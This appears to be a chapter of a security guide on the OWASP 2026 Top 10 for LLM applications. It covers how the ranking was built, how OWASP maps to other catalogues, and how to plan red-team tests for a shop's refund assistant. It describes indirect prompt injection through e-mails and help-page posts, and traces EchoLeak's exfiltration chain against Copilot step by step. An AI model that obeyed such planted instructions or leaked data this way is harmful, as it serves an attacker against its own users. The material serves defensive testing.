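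### The same number in different editions

OWASP renumbers the categories whenever it changes their order, so a category number is ambiguous without the year. LLM06 was sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026.

| 2026 edition | 2025 edition | Nearest entry in the 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | LLM06 |
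| LLM03 Excessive Agency | LLM06 | LLM08, with parts of LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | LLM03 | LLM05 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | LLM10 | LLM04 Model Denial of Service, with parts of LLM10 Model Theft |
| LLM07 Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM09 Overreliance |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | None |
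| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 | None |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | LLM05 | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling |

The rows match only approximately. For example, Strategize Your Career lists misinformation as new in 2025, although it covers much of what the overreliance entry covered, which was people trusting a model too readily. The scope of an entry can also change while its name stays the same, so a supplier that tested the shop's assistant for prompt injection under the 2025 edition may not have tried instructions hidden in pictures.

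When Eric checked OWASP's website on 5 August 2026, one page offered the 2026 edition, while the main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest. This was still true a week later. It is therefore safest to include the year with every entry number, as OWASP does in "LLM03:2026", and to ask for the year whenever a scanner or a consultant's report gives only the number.

### How votes and incidents make the ranking

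In earlier editions, practitioners' votes on which risks mattered most decided the order. In 2026 the project compared the vote with records of actual incidents. It collected 7,714 of them from public vulnerability databases and from a database of harm caused by AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project then built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and that these could sort 6,639 of the incidents. The other 1,075, about 14%, were too vague.

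The incident total combines flaws in named software, taken from vulnerability databases, with things that happened to people, taken from harm databases. A researcher may have reported a flaw before any criminal used it, so some of the "incidents" may not have involved an attack. The published accounts of the method don't give the proportions of each kind.

The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, the project leaders justify this weighting by saying that the list "is a consensus product" and that one noisy year of data shouldn't overturn the judgement of the people doing the work. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third because it ranked high in both the vote and the incident data. Unbounded consumption rose four places, mainly because practitioners had become more worried about cost. Misinformation rose two places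 because of the incident data, although the vote didn't support the rise.

The ranking depends on both the percentage weights and what the project multiplied by them, which could be each category's rank, its share of the votes, or some other score. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes the method at length and gives the weights, but not the formula. ReversingLabs, Help Net Security and Citadelo do not give the formula either. Any calculation from the weights alone is therefore illustrative, but even a simple one produces a puzzling result.

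Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have ranked 11th at best by incidents alone, so the project must have sorted incidents into more than ten categories. This table shows a hypothetical case in which the project averaged the ranks and the lowest average won. The other ranks in the table are assumptions, chosen to fit the published descriptions.

| Category | Rank in the vote | Rank by incidents | Weighted average |
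|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.0 |
| Excessive Agency | 3 | 3 | 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.0 |
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 11 | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 1 | 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.0 |

OWASP probably did not rank the categories by a plain average of their vote and incident ranks. That method puts misinformation about where OWASP put it, but it puts prompt injection third instead of first. The assumptions about the other two categories would have to be badly wrong to change this. If sensitive information disclosure was second in the vote, it would rank above prompt injection with any incident rank from first to seventh, and Citadelo reports that the vote and the incidents fully agreed about it.

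An average of scores could give OWASP's result, because scores, unlike ranks, show the size of a lead. Suppose each category can receive up to 100 points from the vote and 100 from the incidents, and the vote counts for three quarters of the average. Prompt injection, with 100 points from the vote and none from the incidents, would average 75. A rival with 100 points from the incidents would need at least 67 from the vote to overtake it, so prompt injection would stay first if the voters preferred it by a wide enough margin.

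The project may also have limited how far the incidents could move an entry. ReversingLabs reports that, according to the leaders, a quarter of the weight can shift an entry "by a tier" when the vote and the data differ widely, but it doesn't report how many places make a tier. Alternatively, the leaders may have adjusted the result by hand. Citadelo writes that expert opinion kept prompt injection in first place, and Invicti calls the leaders' explanation for prompt injection's low incident count the main reason it is still there. If the leaders did adjust the result, "75% and 25%" would not fully describe the method. However, ReversingLabs reports that the balance between the vote and the data determined every final place. Readers could check these explanations if the project published the vote totals, the incident counts and the formula together.

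Under almost any of these rules, the order mainly reflects what practitioners believe. With averaged ranks, moving from first to eleventh by incidents changes an entry's average by 2.5 points, the same as moving slightly more than three places in the vote. A company that wants to know what goes wrong most often would learn more from the incident counts than from the published ranking.

### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

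The project leaders call their explanation a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes them as writing that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If they are right, a low count would show that these defences work and wouldn't mean that they are unnecessary.

This explains the ranking only if attackers try prompt injection often and defences stop most attempts. Companies must also defend less successfully against the other categories, or the counts for those would have fallen just as far. All of this is possible. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, ordinary injected commands rarely worked, but the attack designed around role confusion usually did, so there is less reason to think that defences stop a skilled attacker.

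The explanation is also in tension with other statements by its supporters. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them, and Citadelo states that no reliable prevention exists. An unreliable defence can still stop most attempts, so these statements don't directly contradict the defence effect. But Invicti goes further and tells readers that low counts mean "the defenses are working", which a count of recorded incidents cannot show by itself.

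The reason is that an attack has to pass several stages before it adds one to the count. Somebody must attempt it, it must succeed, the victim must notice, someone must report it publicly, and a classifier must file it under prompt injection. The recorded number is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that survives each later stage. These two invented worlds produce the same record:

| Stage | Strong defences | Weak defences, poor records |
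|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Successful | 1%: 100 | 20%: 2,000 |
| Noticed by the victim | 50%: 50 | 10%: 200 |
| Reported publicly | 10%: 5 | 5%: 10 |
| Filed under prompt injection | 40%: 2 | 20%: 2 |

In the second world there are twenty times as many successful attacks, and a reader of the database would have no idea.

Reporting habits probably account for part of the low count. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard public catalogue of software flaws, gives each flaw in a product its own number. While working on an earlier edition of the list, Wilson said that some CVE descriptions were "not conducive to recording the risks" of large language models, according to Malware News. For example, if an injected e-mail wins a fraudster €90 from the shop, the fault lies in how the shop connected its model to its refund tool. No other company runs the same product,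 so there is no product flaw for CVE to number. The shop may also never notice the injection and may write the money off as ordinary refund fraud.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a new European law, will improve the record for some products. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. But as Constantin points out, the act governs products, not how a company deploys an agent, so the shop's €90 would probably stay out of the record.

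How the project sorted incidents may matter just as much. An attack that begins with injection and ends in a data leak belongs to at least two categories. DCOD's examples of excessive agency include a coding assistant connected to the database service Supabase, which exposed entire databases because it was using an unrestricted administrator's account. Yet OWASP's own entry on prompt injection, quoted in NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), describes much the same kind of attack, in which somebody plants text in a support ticket and the model, acting with a user's greater privileges, empties a database. DCOD also treats the altering of instructions for Amazon's coding assistant as excessive agency, though it could as easily count as a supply-chain attack.

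The published accounts don't specify whether an incident could count in more than one category. If OWASP's classifiers gave each incident only one category and chose it by the damage, many injections would have been counted under other entries. The incident ranking also depends on how broad each category is. Splitting sensitive information disclosure into leaks of personal data and leaks of passwords would have lowered its place, even with the same number of leaks.

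Finally, attackers may have had little to gain. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, another of the specialists ReversingLabs interviewed, recalls that when the list began, most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools. Tricking one of those might embarrass its owner, but it would not pay a thief €90, as tricking the shop's assistant could. If this is the main reason, incidents should become more common as more assistants get tools, even if defences stay the same.

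Each of these explanations could be tested with different data. To measure the effect of defences, researchers would have to compare similar applications with strong and weak defences, and companies would have to publish how many injections they block and how many get through. Red teams could measure how often victims notice an attack by carrying out successful injections and checking whether anyone raises an alarm. Comparing companies' private incident logs with the public databases would show how much goes unreported. The effect of classification would be the easiest to test because OWASP already has the records. Several people could relabel a random sample, recording separately how the attacker got in and what harm resulted. If a third of the leaks began with an injection, classification would explain much of the low count.

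Until someone does this work, the defence effect is a reasonable guess. Prompt injection may deserve first place regardless of any count, because it is a way into an application that can set off most of the other failures, and nobody has a complete fix for it.

### Misinformation as the opposite case

The opposite happened with misinformation, which practitioners voted near the bottom but which ranked near the top in the incident record. Invicti calls this the widest gap in the list. It attributes the gap to many teams still assuming that a person will read a wrong answer in a chat window and might catch it, whereas newer applications pass the answer straight to the next step. In its example, an engineer spends three hours investigating a serious flaw that a programming assistant reported but that doesn't exist.

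Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* suggests that security people underrate failures that involve no attacker because they are used to thinking about attackers. That seems plausible, and a voter who takes "security risk" literally would be right to rank misinformation low. Mend.io also says that, according to the incident record, failures without an attacker are the most expensive. The published figures don't support this, because they show how often each kind of failure appears in the databases but give no costs, and a hundred wrong answers to product questions may cost less than one stolen customer file.

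Misinformation would be easy to find at the stages where injections could be missed. It needs no attacker, and the victim has the false answer in writing. A database of AI harms is a natural place to report it, but a database of software flaws may have no suitable category for it. Misinformation could therefore rank high partly because the project included a harm database among its sources. Ranking the risks separately for each kind of database would show how much this contributed.

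People have read the two results somewhat inconsistently. The project leaders explained why the incident record was misleading when it contradicted the voters' top ranking of injection, but commentators took the record as a correction when it contradicted the voters' low ranking of misinformation. Both readings may be right, since there is a specific reason to expect the record to undercount injection. But anyone who doubts the record on injection should also ask whether it overstates misinformation.

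### Whether every entry is an attack

Misinformation is on OWASP's list of security risks, but it is usually a safety failure. When the assistant misreads the courier's note, there is no attacker for a red team to imitate, so a team told to attack the system could miss the problem. An attacker can also cause misinformation. In the example of the hostile help-page post, the attack is a prompt injection and the false answer is its effect. OWASP's diagram allows for such cases by placing misinformation among the harms.

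Unbounded consumption can result from an attack or a malfunction. Someone who deliberately sends the shop e-mails that are expensive to process is carrying out an attack known as "denial of wallet". But Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that an agent caught in a loop can also exhaust a budget, with no attacker involved. If the shop's payment system went down one evening and the assistant retried a €12 refund four thousand times, the invoice from the model's supplier would look the same as it would after an attack.

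There is a good case for keeping both categories in the list, because the shop loses money either way and one limit on spending would help against both causes. But prompt injection is something an adversary does, while misinformation is a fault in the output, so the two are hard to rank against each other. The shop's testers need to act as attackers for some entries and as ordinary customers with ordinary questions for others.

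The project leaders also say that this list covers the model as a component of an application, while a model that acts through tools and remembers earlier sessions falls under OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The shop's assistant does both. Excessive agency still ranks third in the component list, and its entry refers readers to the agentic list.

### Who pays for the list and who helps to write it

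Companies that sell protection against these risks also support the project that ranks them. OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors in September: F5 and WitnessAI (gold), and Evoke Security and Mondoo (silver). Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* describes the company as a gold sponsor too. Palo Alto Networks says in OWASP's announcement that it contributes to the list. The project also runs a directory of AI security products, with a section for red teaming. Wilson, who founded the list, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin advises readers to keep both roles in mind.

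Vendors have good reasons to take part, and they see attacks on many customers, while the shop sees only attacks on itself. A free list of this size would also be hard to produce without people whose employers let them work on it. But vendors gain if buyers worry about the risks their products address. This can affect the vote even if everyone is honest, because a person who spends all day stopping prompt injections will naturally think prompt injection is important.

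Some evidence suggests that sponsors do not dictate the list's contents. The four new sponsors were announced a month after the list came out, and none of the published accounts describes a sponsor changing a rank. The main advice of the 2026 edition, as quoted by Help Net Security, is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit the damage a fooled model can do. Much of that costs little. For example, the shop can remove its refund tool's power to cancel orders without buying anything. Even Mend.io, which sells AI security products, says that most of the recommended measures are twenty years old.

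Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he doubts excessive agency should rank so high. He argues that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own flaws, and that companies should invest in noticing failures quickly instead of adding more approvals. His objection is somewhat convincing for software that maintains itself, but less so for a support assistant, which doesn't need the power to cancel orders to answer product questions.

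Commercial interest is easier to see in how companies present the list. Michael Bargury, who co-founded Zenity, a seller of security for AI agents, says in OWASP's announcement that judgement and incidents match most clearly on excessive agency. Citadelo, which sells security tests, says OWASP has the most confidence in the entry on sensitive information disclosure. Its article ends by offering a test aligned with the new list. Much of the detailed public commentary on the 2026 edition comes from companies with similar commercial interests.

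The incident data could limit vendors' influence on the ranking, but it counts for only a quarter of the weight, and the project chose the databases and built the classifiers. The project could check for that influence better by publishing the votes by type of employer and recalculating the order without the people who sell defences. If prompt injection stayed first among voters from banks, hospitals and shops, there would be much less reason to suspect that vendors had put it there.

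## Choosing among catalogues of AI attacks and weaknesses

OWASP's ten categories describe what can go wrong in an LLM application. The shop's testers also need to know how attackers work, its engineers need to know which kind of mistake to repair, and someone has to track known flaws in the software the shop uses. Other catalogues hold this information. Test reports often cite several of them together, although their entries may describe different kinds of things.

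| Catalogue | What one entry describes | Edition and size |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | A risk to an application | August 2026: 10 risks |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | A risk from a model that acts | December 2025: 10 risks |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique for attacking AI systems | October 2025: 66 techniques under 15 tactics |
| MITRE ATT&CK | A technique for attacking computer networks | Version 18, October 2025: 216 techniques under 14 tactics for company networks |
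| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | A kind of mistake in software or hardware | More than 900 weaknesses |
| CVE | One flaw in a particular product | More than 300,000 records |
| NIST AI 100-2 | A class of attack on machine learning | March 2025 |
| NIST AI 600-1 | A risk that generative AI creates or makes worse | July 2024: 12 risks |

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE and runs the CVE programme. It revises ATLAS and ATT&CK often, so the totals above are only a guide to their size, and testers should report which version they used.

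ATT&CK describes how real intruders behave. Its tactics are an attacker's goals along the way, such as getting into a network or carrying data out, and its techniques are ways of achieving them. ATLAS uses the same structure for attacks on AI systems. A thief who gets a support employee's password with a false login page is using phishing, an ATT&CK technique. If he instead plants instructions in a post under a help page, he is using indirect prompt injection, an ATLAS technique.

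CWE covers the mistakes programmers make. Suppose the shop's refund tool accepts any order number without checking that the order belongs to the person who wrote in. CWE has long had an entry for this mistake, called authorisation bypass through a user-controlled key, and the repair is the same whether the number comes from a language model or a web form. In 2024 MITRE added an entry for failing to neutralise outside text before it goes into a model's prompt (CWE-1427). This entry fits less well, because a CWE entry normally names a mistake that a careful programmer could have avoided, and nobody yet knows how to neutralise natural language completely.

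The two NIST documents have similar numbers but different uses. AI 100-2 classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by whether the attack comes during training or afterwards. For generative AI, the goals are to make the system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information or use it for something its makers forbid. AI 600-1 supplements NIST's general framework for managing AI risk. It lists 12 risks, which include information security but also false output, bias and environmental damage, so much of the document concerns harm that no attacker causes.

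### The ten agentic risks

OWASP wrote its second list for agents. The table gives each of its categories with an example from the shop and the nearest entry in the LLM list. The matches are approximate.

| Agentic category | Example in the shop | Nearest LLM entry (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An e-mail makes the assistant work towards a false refund | LLM01 |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | A thief gets the assistant to issue fifty small refunds | LLM03 |
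| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The assistant uses its own access to refund a stranger's order | LLM03 |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A mail connector secretly copies every reply | LLM04 |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | None: the assistant cannot run code | LLM10 |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | A false approval stays in a case summary | LLM01, LLM05 |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | None: the shop has one agent | None |
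| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A misread delivery note causes a refund, a false entry in the file and then a second refund | LLM07, in part |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An employee approves a claim because the assistant's summary sounds certain | LLM07 |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The assistant goes on refunding undamaged goods after the e-mail that started it is gone | None |

Two of the ten entries in the agentic list have no counterpart in the LLM list, and several others match only loosely. A team that read only the LLM list could therefore fail to ask, for example, what happens after the first wrong refund. The agentic list, however, has no entry devoted to the cost of running the application, which is sixth in the LLM list.

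### When a component becomes an actor

One of OWASP's two lists covers models used as components, and the other covers models that act. The project leads, quoted by Help Net Security, distinguish a model that acts by its tools, memory that lasts between sessions and downstream consequences.

The shop's assistant has all three, yet it would be strange to stop applying the LLM list to it. The third entry in that list is excessive agency, and a model without tools has little agency. If only the agentic list applied to models with tools, that third entry would apply to almost nothing.

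Small changes to the assistant show where the boundary is unclear. If it only drafted replies and an employee issued each refund, it would be a component. If it kept the refund tool but the shop deleted the case summaries, it would have a tool and consequences but no memory, and the leads' wording doesn't settle whether two of the three features are enough. A strict reading would make the assistant a component again, although a thief could still get €100 at a time from it, and for this application the power to pay matters far more than the memory.

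In slides that NIST hosts, OWASP suggests a gradual progression from simple chatbots, through company chatbots that retrieve data, to agents that plan several steps and use memory to drive their tools, and finally to systems of many agents. The shop's assistant is somewhere in the middle. Respan (2026), a company that sells red-teaming software, writes that many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two lists and that OWASP advises people to read both.

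That advice is sensible, but it doesn't tell the testers where to file a finding. They could ask how many steps the failure took. When one injected e-mail leads directly to one false refund, the LLM list describes the failure well enough. The injection is LLM01, and the tool's needless permissions are LLM03. When the e-mail leaves a false approval in a case summary and the refund follows a month later, the testers also need the agentic list's entry on memory. A repair that checked only for suspicious e-mails on the day of a refund would miss the second case. This isn't OWASP's rule, and some failures will still fit both lists, but it lets the testers base their choice on what they can read in the logs.

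### EchoLeak, one attack in every catalogue

The differences are easier to see in a real attack than in the definitions. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their e-mail, files and chats. In June 2025 Microsoft and Aim Security, the company that found the flaw, disclosed that an outsider could extract confidential data from Copilot by sending an employee one e-mail. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. Aim called the attack EchoLeak, and the flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

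The attack depended on a chain of failures. Copilot searched e-mail from strangers together with the company's internal documents. A classifier meant to catch injected instructions let the e-mail through because it seemed to be written to the human recipient. Later the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, and the search retrieved the e-mail along with confidential material. The model followed the stranger's instructions and put some of that material into a web address in its answer. A filter for links to outside sites missed the address because of the way it was written. The employee's program then automatically tried to load the address as a picture. It could load pictures only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service passed the request on to the attacker.

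If any one of these links had held, the data would have stayed inside the company. The catalogues divide the chain as follows.

| Catalogue | Closest entries | Part of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | LLM01 Prompt Injection; LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure; LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Way in; harm; automatic loading of the address |
| OWASP agentic list | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | The model serves the stranger instead of the employee |
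| ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection; data leakage; exfiltration through the displayed response | Each step that involves the model |
| ATT&CK | Exfiltration over a web service | The last step |
| CWE | CWE-1427, on outside text in prompts; CWE-1426, on unchecked model output | Two mistakes in the design |
| CVE | CVE-2025-32711 | The whole flaw, in this product only |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection, with the goal of compromising privacy | Route and goal |
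| NIST AI 600-1 | Information security; data privacy | Kinds of risk |

The CVE number is the only identifier in the table specific to EchoLeak, so a customer can use it to ask Microsoft whether the flaw has been fixed. But the public record describes the flaw in a single sentence about command injection and disclosure over a network, which is too little to reconstruct the attack chain. A red team planning a similar test on another assistant would learn more from the ATLAS techniques. ATT&CK describes the middle of this attack poorly. The attack starts with an e-mail from a stranger, like phishing, but phishing normally works by deceiving a person, and here the employee only asked a question.

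### How the classifier's rule changes the count

EchoLeak fits at least three of OWASP's LLM categories, and arguably two more. Copilot could read everything the employee could, even while a stranger's text was in its prompt, which looks like the excessive permissions in LLM03. Respan paraphrases that entry as covering damaging actions that follow from unexpected or manipulated output, whatever made the model misbehave. But Copilot only wrote an answer, which is not an action in the usual sense, so a strict classifier would leave LLM03 out.

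The other doubtful category is LLM09, on vectors and embeddings. According to Respan, OWASP separates it from prompt injection because it concerns how similarity search works, and many such attacks succeed even when the retrieved text contains no instructions. EchoLeak's e-mail did contain instructions, but Aim's researchers also described ways to write such an e-mail so that the search would retrieve it for many different questions, which exploits similarity search. Both classifications seem defensible for that version of the attack.

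Even the clearer matches depend on the edition of the OWASP list. Invicti reports that OWASP widened its improper output handling category in 2026 to explicitly cover programs that load external URLs from a model's answer. This gives testers more reason to put EchoLeak in that category now than they had in the summer of 2025.

Such choices can change a whole set of statistics. For example, in 40 of the 100 incidents in an invented database, an e-mail with injected instructions makes an assistant leak data through an automatically loaded picture, as in EchoLeak. In the other 60, an assistant gives data to a stranger who asks for it.

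| Counting rule | Prompt injection | Information disclosure | Output handling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category, by what started the failure | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| One category, by the harm | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Every category that applies | 40 | 100 | 40 | 180 |

The second rule leaves out prompt injection, even though it caused two fifths of the leaks. Output handling is counted only under the third. A rule like the second may partly explain the low count for prompt injection in OWASP's 2026 data. In its own records, the shop can list separately how each attack got in, which controls failed and what harm followed, and then count the same incidents under any of the rules.

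OWASP's definitions separate neighbouring categories of failure well, but an incident that contains two of the failures still can't be placed in a single category. Adding categories wouldn't help, because EchoLeak could then be filed under even more of them. OWASP decided against new categories in 2026 because, according to Respan, thin ones would fragment the list.

### What a mapping can carry over

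The 2026 edition ends with an appendix that maps the ten LLM risks to nine frameworks. Invicti lists these as ATLAS, ATT&CK, CWE, NIST AI 600-1, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, OWASP's agentic list, OWASP's guide to data security in generative AI, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix and OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of flaws. SC Media calls all nine "external", although three are OWASP's own. The appendix omits CVE and AI 100-2. Omitting CVE makes sense because it catalogues individual flaws, so the mapping would need a new entry for almost every new CVE record.

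The appendix is useful as an index. If the shop's engineers already sort their repairs by CWE number, they can look up which of those numbers relate to excessive agency without learning a new system. A red team that has picked a risk from OWASP's list can find ATLAS techniques that exploit it. Someone who has to answer a large customer's questionnaire about NIST's framework can find which test results are relevant.

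In the 2025 edition, these references were scattered across the entries. The new appendix puts them in one place and states which version of each framework it used. Invicti considers this the most immediately useful structural change for people who run compliance programmes, because the references now stay fixed when a framework changes. However, they also become outdated. If MITRE splits a technique in two, the appendix will still point to the original, and a team using the newest ATLAS will have to match the reference to the new techniques itself.

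A mapping between catalogues links entries that have something in common, but few linked entries cover exactly the same cases. NIST AI 100-2, for instance, treats direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection as separate classes, while OWASP puts both kinds of injection into LLM01. A mapping would correctly link LLM01 to both NIST classes.

Suppose a consultant tests the shop's assistant only by typing hostile instructions into the employees' console. She records "direct prompting", the correct NIST class. The shop's compliance officer looks up the OWASP number and writes "LLM01: tested". A customer who uses NIST's terms looks up LLM01, finds two classes, and concludes that somebody tested indirect injection too, although nobody tried putting hostile posts on the help page. Each of them used the mapping as intended, but LLM01 is broader than the class the consultant recorded, so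 translating to it and back added a class that nobody had tested. Keeping the consultant's original wording next to every translated label would prevent this error.

Repairing a CWE weakness does not necessarily remove the OWASP risk it maps to. An engineer who makes the refund tool check who owns the order has closed a weakness that CWE describes precisely. A mapping may connect that weakness to LLM03, but the tool can still pay without anyone's approval, which is another form of the same OWASP risk. The engineer can therefore mark the CWE finding as repaired, but not LLM03.

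Lists of controls describe what a company should do, but a control may reduce only part of a risk. OWASP compared its agentic list in both directions with AIUC-1, a set of requirements for AI agents, and still identified eight priority areas where AIUC-1 might need new or wider requirements. Agent identity and containing an agent while it runs were prominent among them. A company could therefore find an AIUC-1 control listed for a risk and still be exposed to much of it.

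The same caution applies on a larger scale to OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), a free resource separate from the appendix. It connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ISO standards and the EU's AI Act. That makes 1,275 possible pairings of a vulnerability with a framework, even before counting individual controls. A compliance department could save weeks by starting there, but it would still have to read each control it relied on to check whether the control addressed the shop's problem. An empty cell needs checking too, since it may mean the framework has no suitable control or only that nobody has found one.

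### Choosing by purpose

The choice of catalogue should follow from the decision that somebody has to make with it.

To set priorities, the shop should use OWASP's two lists and remove the risks that depend on things its assistant cannot do, such as exchanging messages with other agents. If the owner also wants to consider harm that occurs without an attacker, AI 600-1 covers more of it. None of the three can show how likely a risk is in her shop, so she has to judge that from her refund records and what the assistant is allowed to do.

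ATLAS is the best starting point for designing attacks because its techniques describe things a tester can attempt. ATT&CK covers the stages that don't involve the model, such as stealing an employee's password. AI 100-2 helps the team vary the goal of an attack. For example, the team could use the same help-page post to try to corrupt an answer, extract an address or make the assistant useless for a day.

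Engineers repairing code should work from CWE, which is specific enough to connect a finding to a known kind of fix. To track known flaws, the shop needs CVE numbers for the products it runs and notices from its suppliers. It also has to keep its own list of flaws in how it connected the refund tool, since CVE doesn't cover those.

One finding may need several labels. If a refund tool accepts another customer's order number, testers can label the finding "LLM03:2026, excessive permissions" in the summary for the owner and "CWE-639, authorisation bypass through a user-controlled key" in the engineer's repair ticket, leaving the CVE number field empty.

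## Turning a list of categories into a test plan

A shop that has chosen OWASP's list still has no tests to run. "LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection" identifies a kind of risk, but it doesn't specify an attacker, a target, the point where the hostile text enters or the result that would count as success. Two testers could both report that they had tested for LLM01, even if one typed a single instruction into the employees' console and the other spent a week getting hostile posts into the help search.

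*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) presents the template that Microsoft's red team uses to describe attacks. It has fields for the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques they use, the weakness that lets the attack work, and its impact. The actor can be a scammer or an ordinary user who means no harm, so the template also fits failures that have no attacker. An OWASP category usually fills only one of these fields. Prompt injection is a technique, excessive agency is a weakness, and sensitive information disclosure is an impact.

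The template suits finished attacks better than planned ones, because testers often learn what the weakness is only by exploiting it. A plan has to state some things the template doesn't ask for, such as the entry point and the criterion of success. One complete test case for the shop could look like this:

| Field | Test case |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A stranger with a free customer account |
| Goal | Send another customer to a false payment page |
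| Entry point | A post under the help page on damaged goods |
| Technique | A passage that poses as a notice from the shop |
| Categories | LLM01:2026 for the route, LLM07:2026 for the false answer |
| Success | A reply to a test customer recommends the false address |
| Budget | 20 requests and half a working day |

### From the system to the test case

Testers start by mapping the application. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of its free online AI Exchange, tells them to list every agent, tool and data source, every boundary between trusted and untrusted parts, and every route by which outside text can enter. The shop already knows most of these routes from following one customer's request through the assistant. It still has to add the employees' console and its suppliers, who can change the model or a connector without anyone writing to the assistant.

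Next, the team names what an attacker would want. The rules of engagement list a false refund, a customer's address and a visit to a false payment page, and the owner might add running up the shop's bill. People outside the security team can often think of other goals. In *OWASP Red Teaming*, Sauter suggests involving legal, marketing and public relations staff, and mentions Air Canada, which was held responsible for advice its chatbot gave a customer. The shop's lawyer would probably worry about the chatbot promising refunds in writing, and an engineer watching the payment log would never see those promises.

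The team selects categories only after this, and it should leave out any tests that the application's design makes pointless. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins*, which documents a popular open-source testing tool, gives the example of testing access between roles when every user has the same role. The shop's customers and employees have different rights, so the team keeps those tests. All ten OWASP categories apply to the shop in some form.

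Testers then have to try each category at each entry point, because a defence at one may be missing at another. For example, a filter on incoming e-mail may not cover posts under the help pages. OWASP's chapter recommends testing prompt injection separately on every external input. It also recommends testing single messages separately from long conversations, since a model that refuses on the first turn may comply by the tenth.

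For techniques, the chapter suggests starting with a published collection of attacks and checking that it includes the main strategies, such as overriding instructions, confusing roles and hiding text by encoding it. The team removes attacks whose success the shop would accept, but keeps them on file in case the shop becomes less tolerant. It then rewrites the others for the application. This rewriting takes most of the skill, because the team learns little about how a chatbot handles refunds from a stock attack that makes it swear.

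Finally, every attack needs a way to recognise success, preferably one that a program can check. In one of OWASP's examples, the input asks for a person's telephone number and the check looks for any series of digits in the reply. In the shop, that check would count a refusal that quoted the customer's order number as a leak. It would be better to give an invented customer a unique telephone number and search for that number, with and without spaces. OWASP's other example looks for a tool call that fetches a password followed by one that sends data outside. When an attack is meant to cause an action, a record of the action is better evidence than anything the model writes about it.

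### A matrix of categories and entry points

Suppose a consultant offers the shop a five-day test "aligned with the OWASP Top 10". The matrix below crosses the ten categories with six entry points. A dash means the team could think of no plausible attack or failure there. For example, the delivery note holds at most 200 characters, which is too few to cost the shop much.

| Category (2026) | E-mail | Help-page post | Delivery note | Case summary | Console | Supplier | Tried |
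|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | tried | untried | untried | untried | tried | – | 2 of 5 |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | tried | untried | untried | untried | tried | – | 2 of 5 |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | tried | untried | untried | untried | untried | – | 1 of 5 |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | – | – | – | – | – | tried | 1 of 1 |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | – | untried | – | untried | – | tried | 1 of 3 |
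| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | tried | untried | – | untried | untried | – | 1 of 4 |
| LLM07 Misinformation | tried | untried | untried | untried | tried | untried | 2 of 6 |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | tried | untried | – | – | tried | – | 2 of 3 |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | tried | untried | – | – | – | – | 1 of 2 |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | tried | untried | untried | untried | – | – | 1 of 4 |
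| All categories | 8 of 8 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 14 of 38 |

The consultant can truthfully write "10 of 10 categories covered", because every row contains at least one "tried", but her work covers only 14 of the 38 relevant cells, or 37%. The bottom row shows that she tried everything by e-mail and nothing through the help-page posts, the delivery notes or the case summaries. The assistant itself fetches strangers' text from these three sources, which account for 21 of the 24 untried cells.

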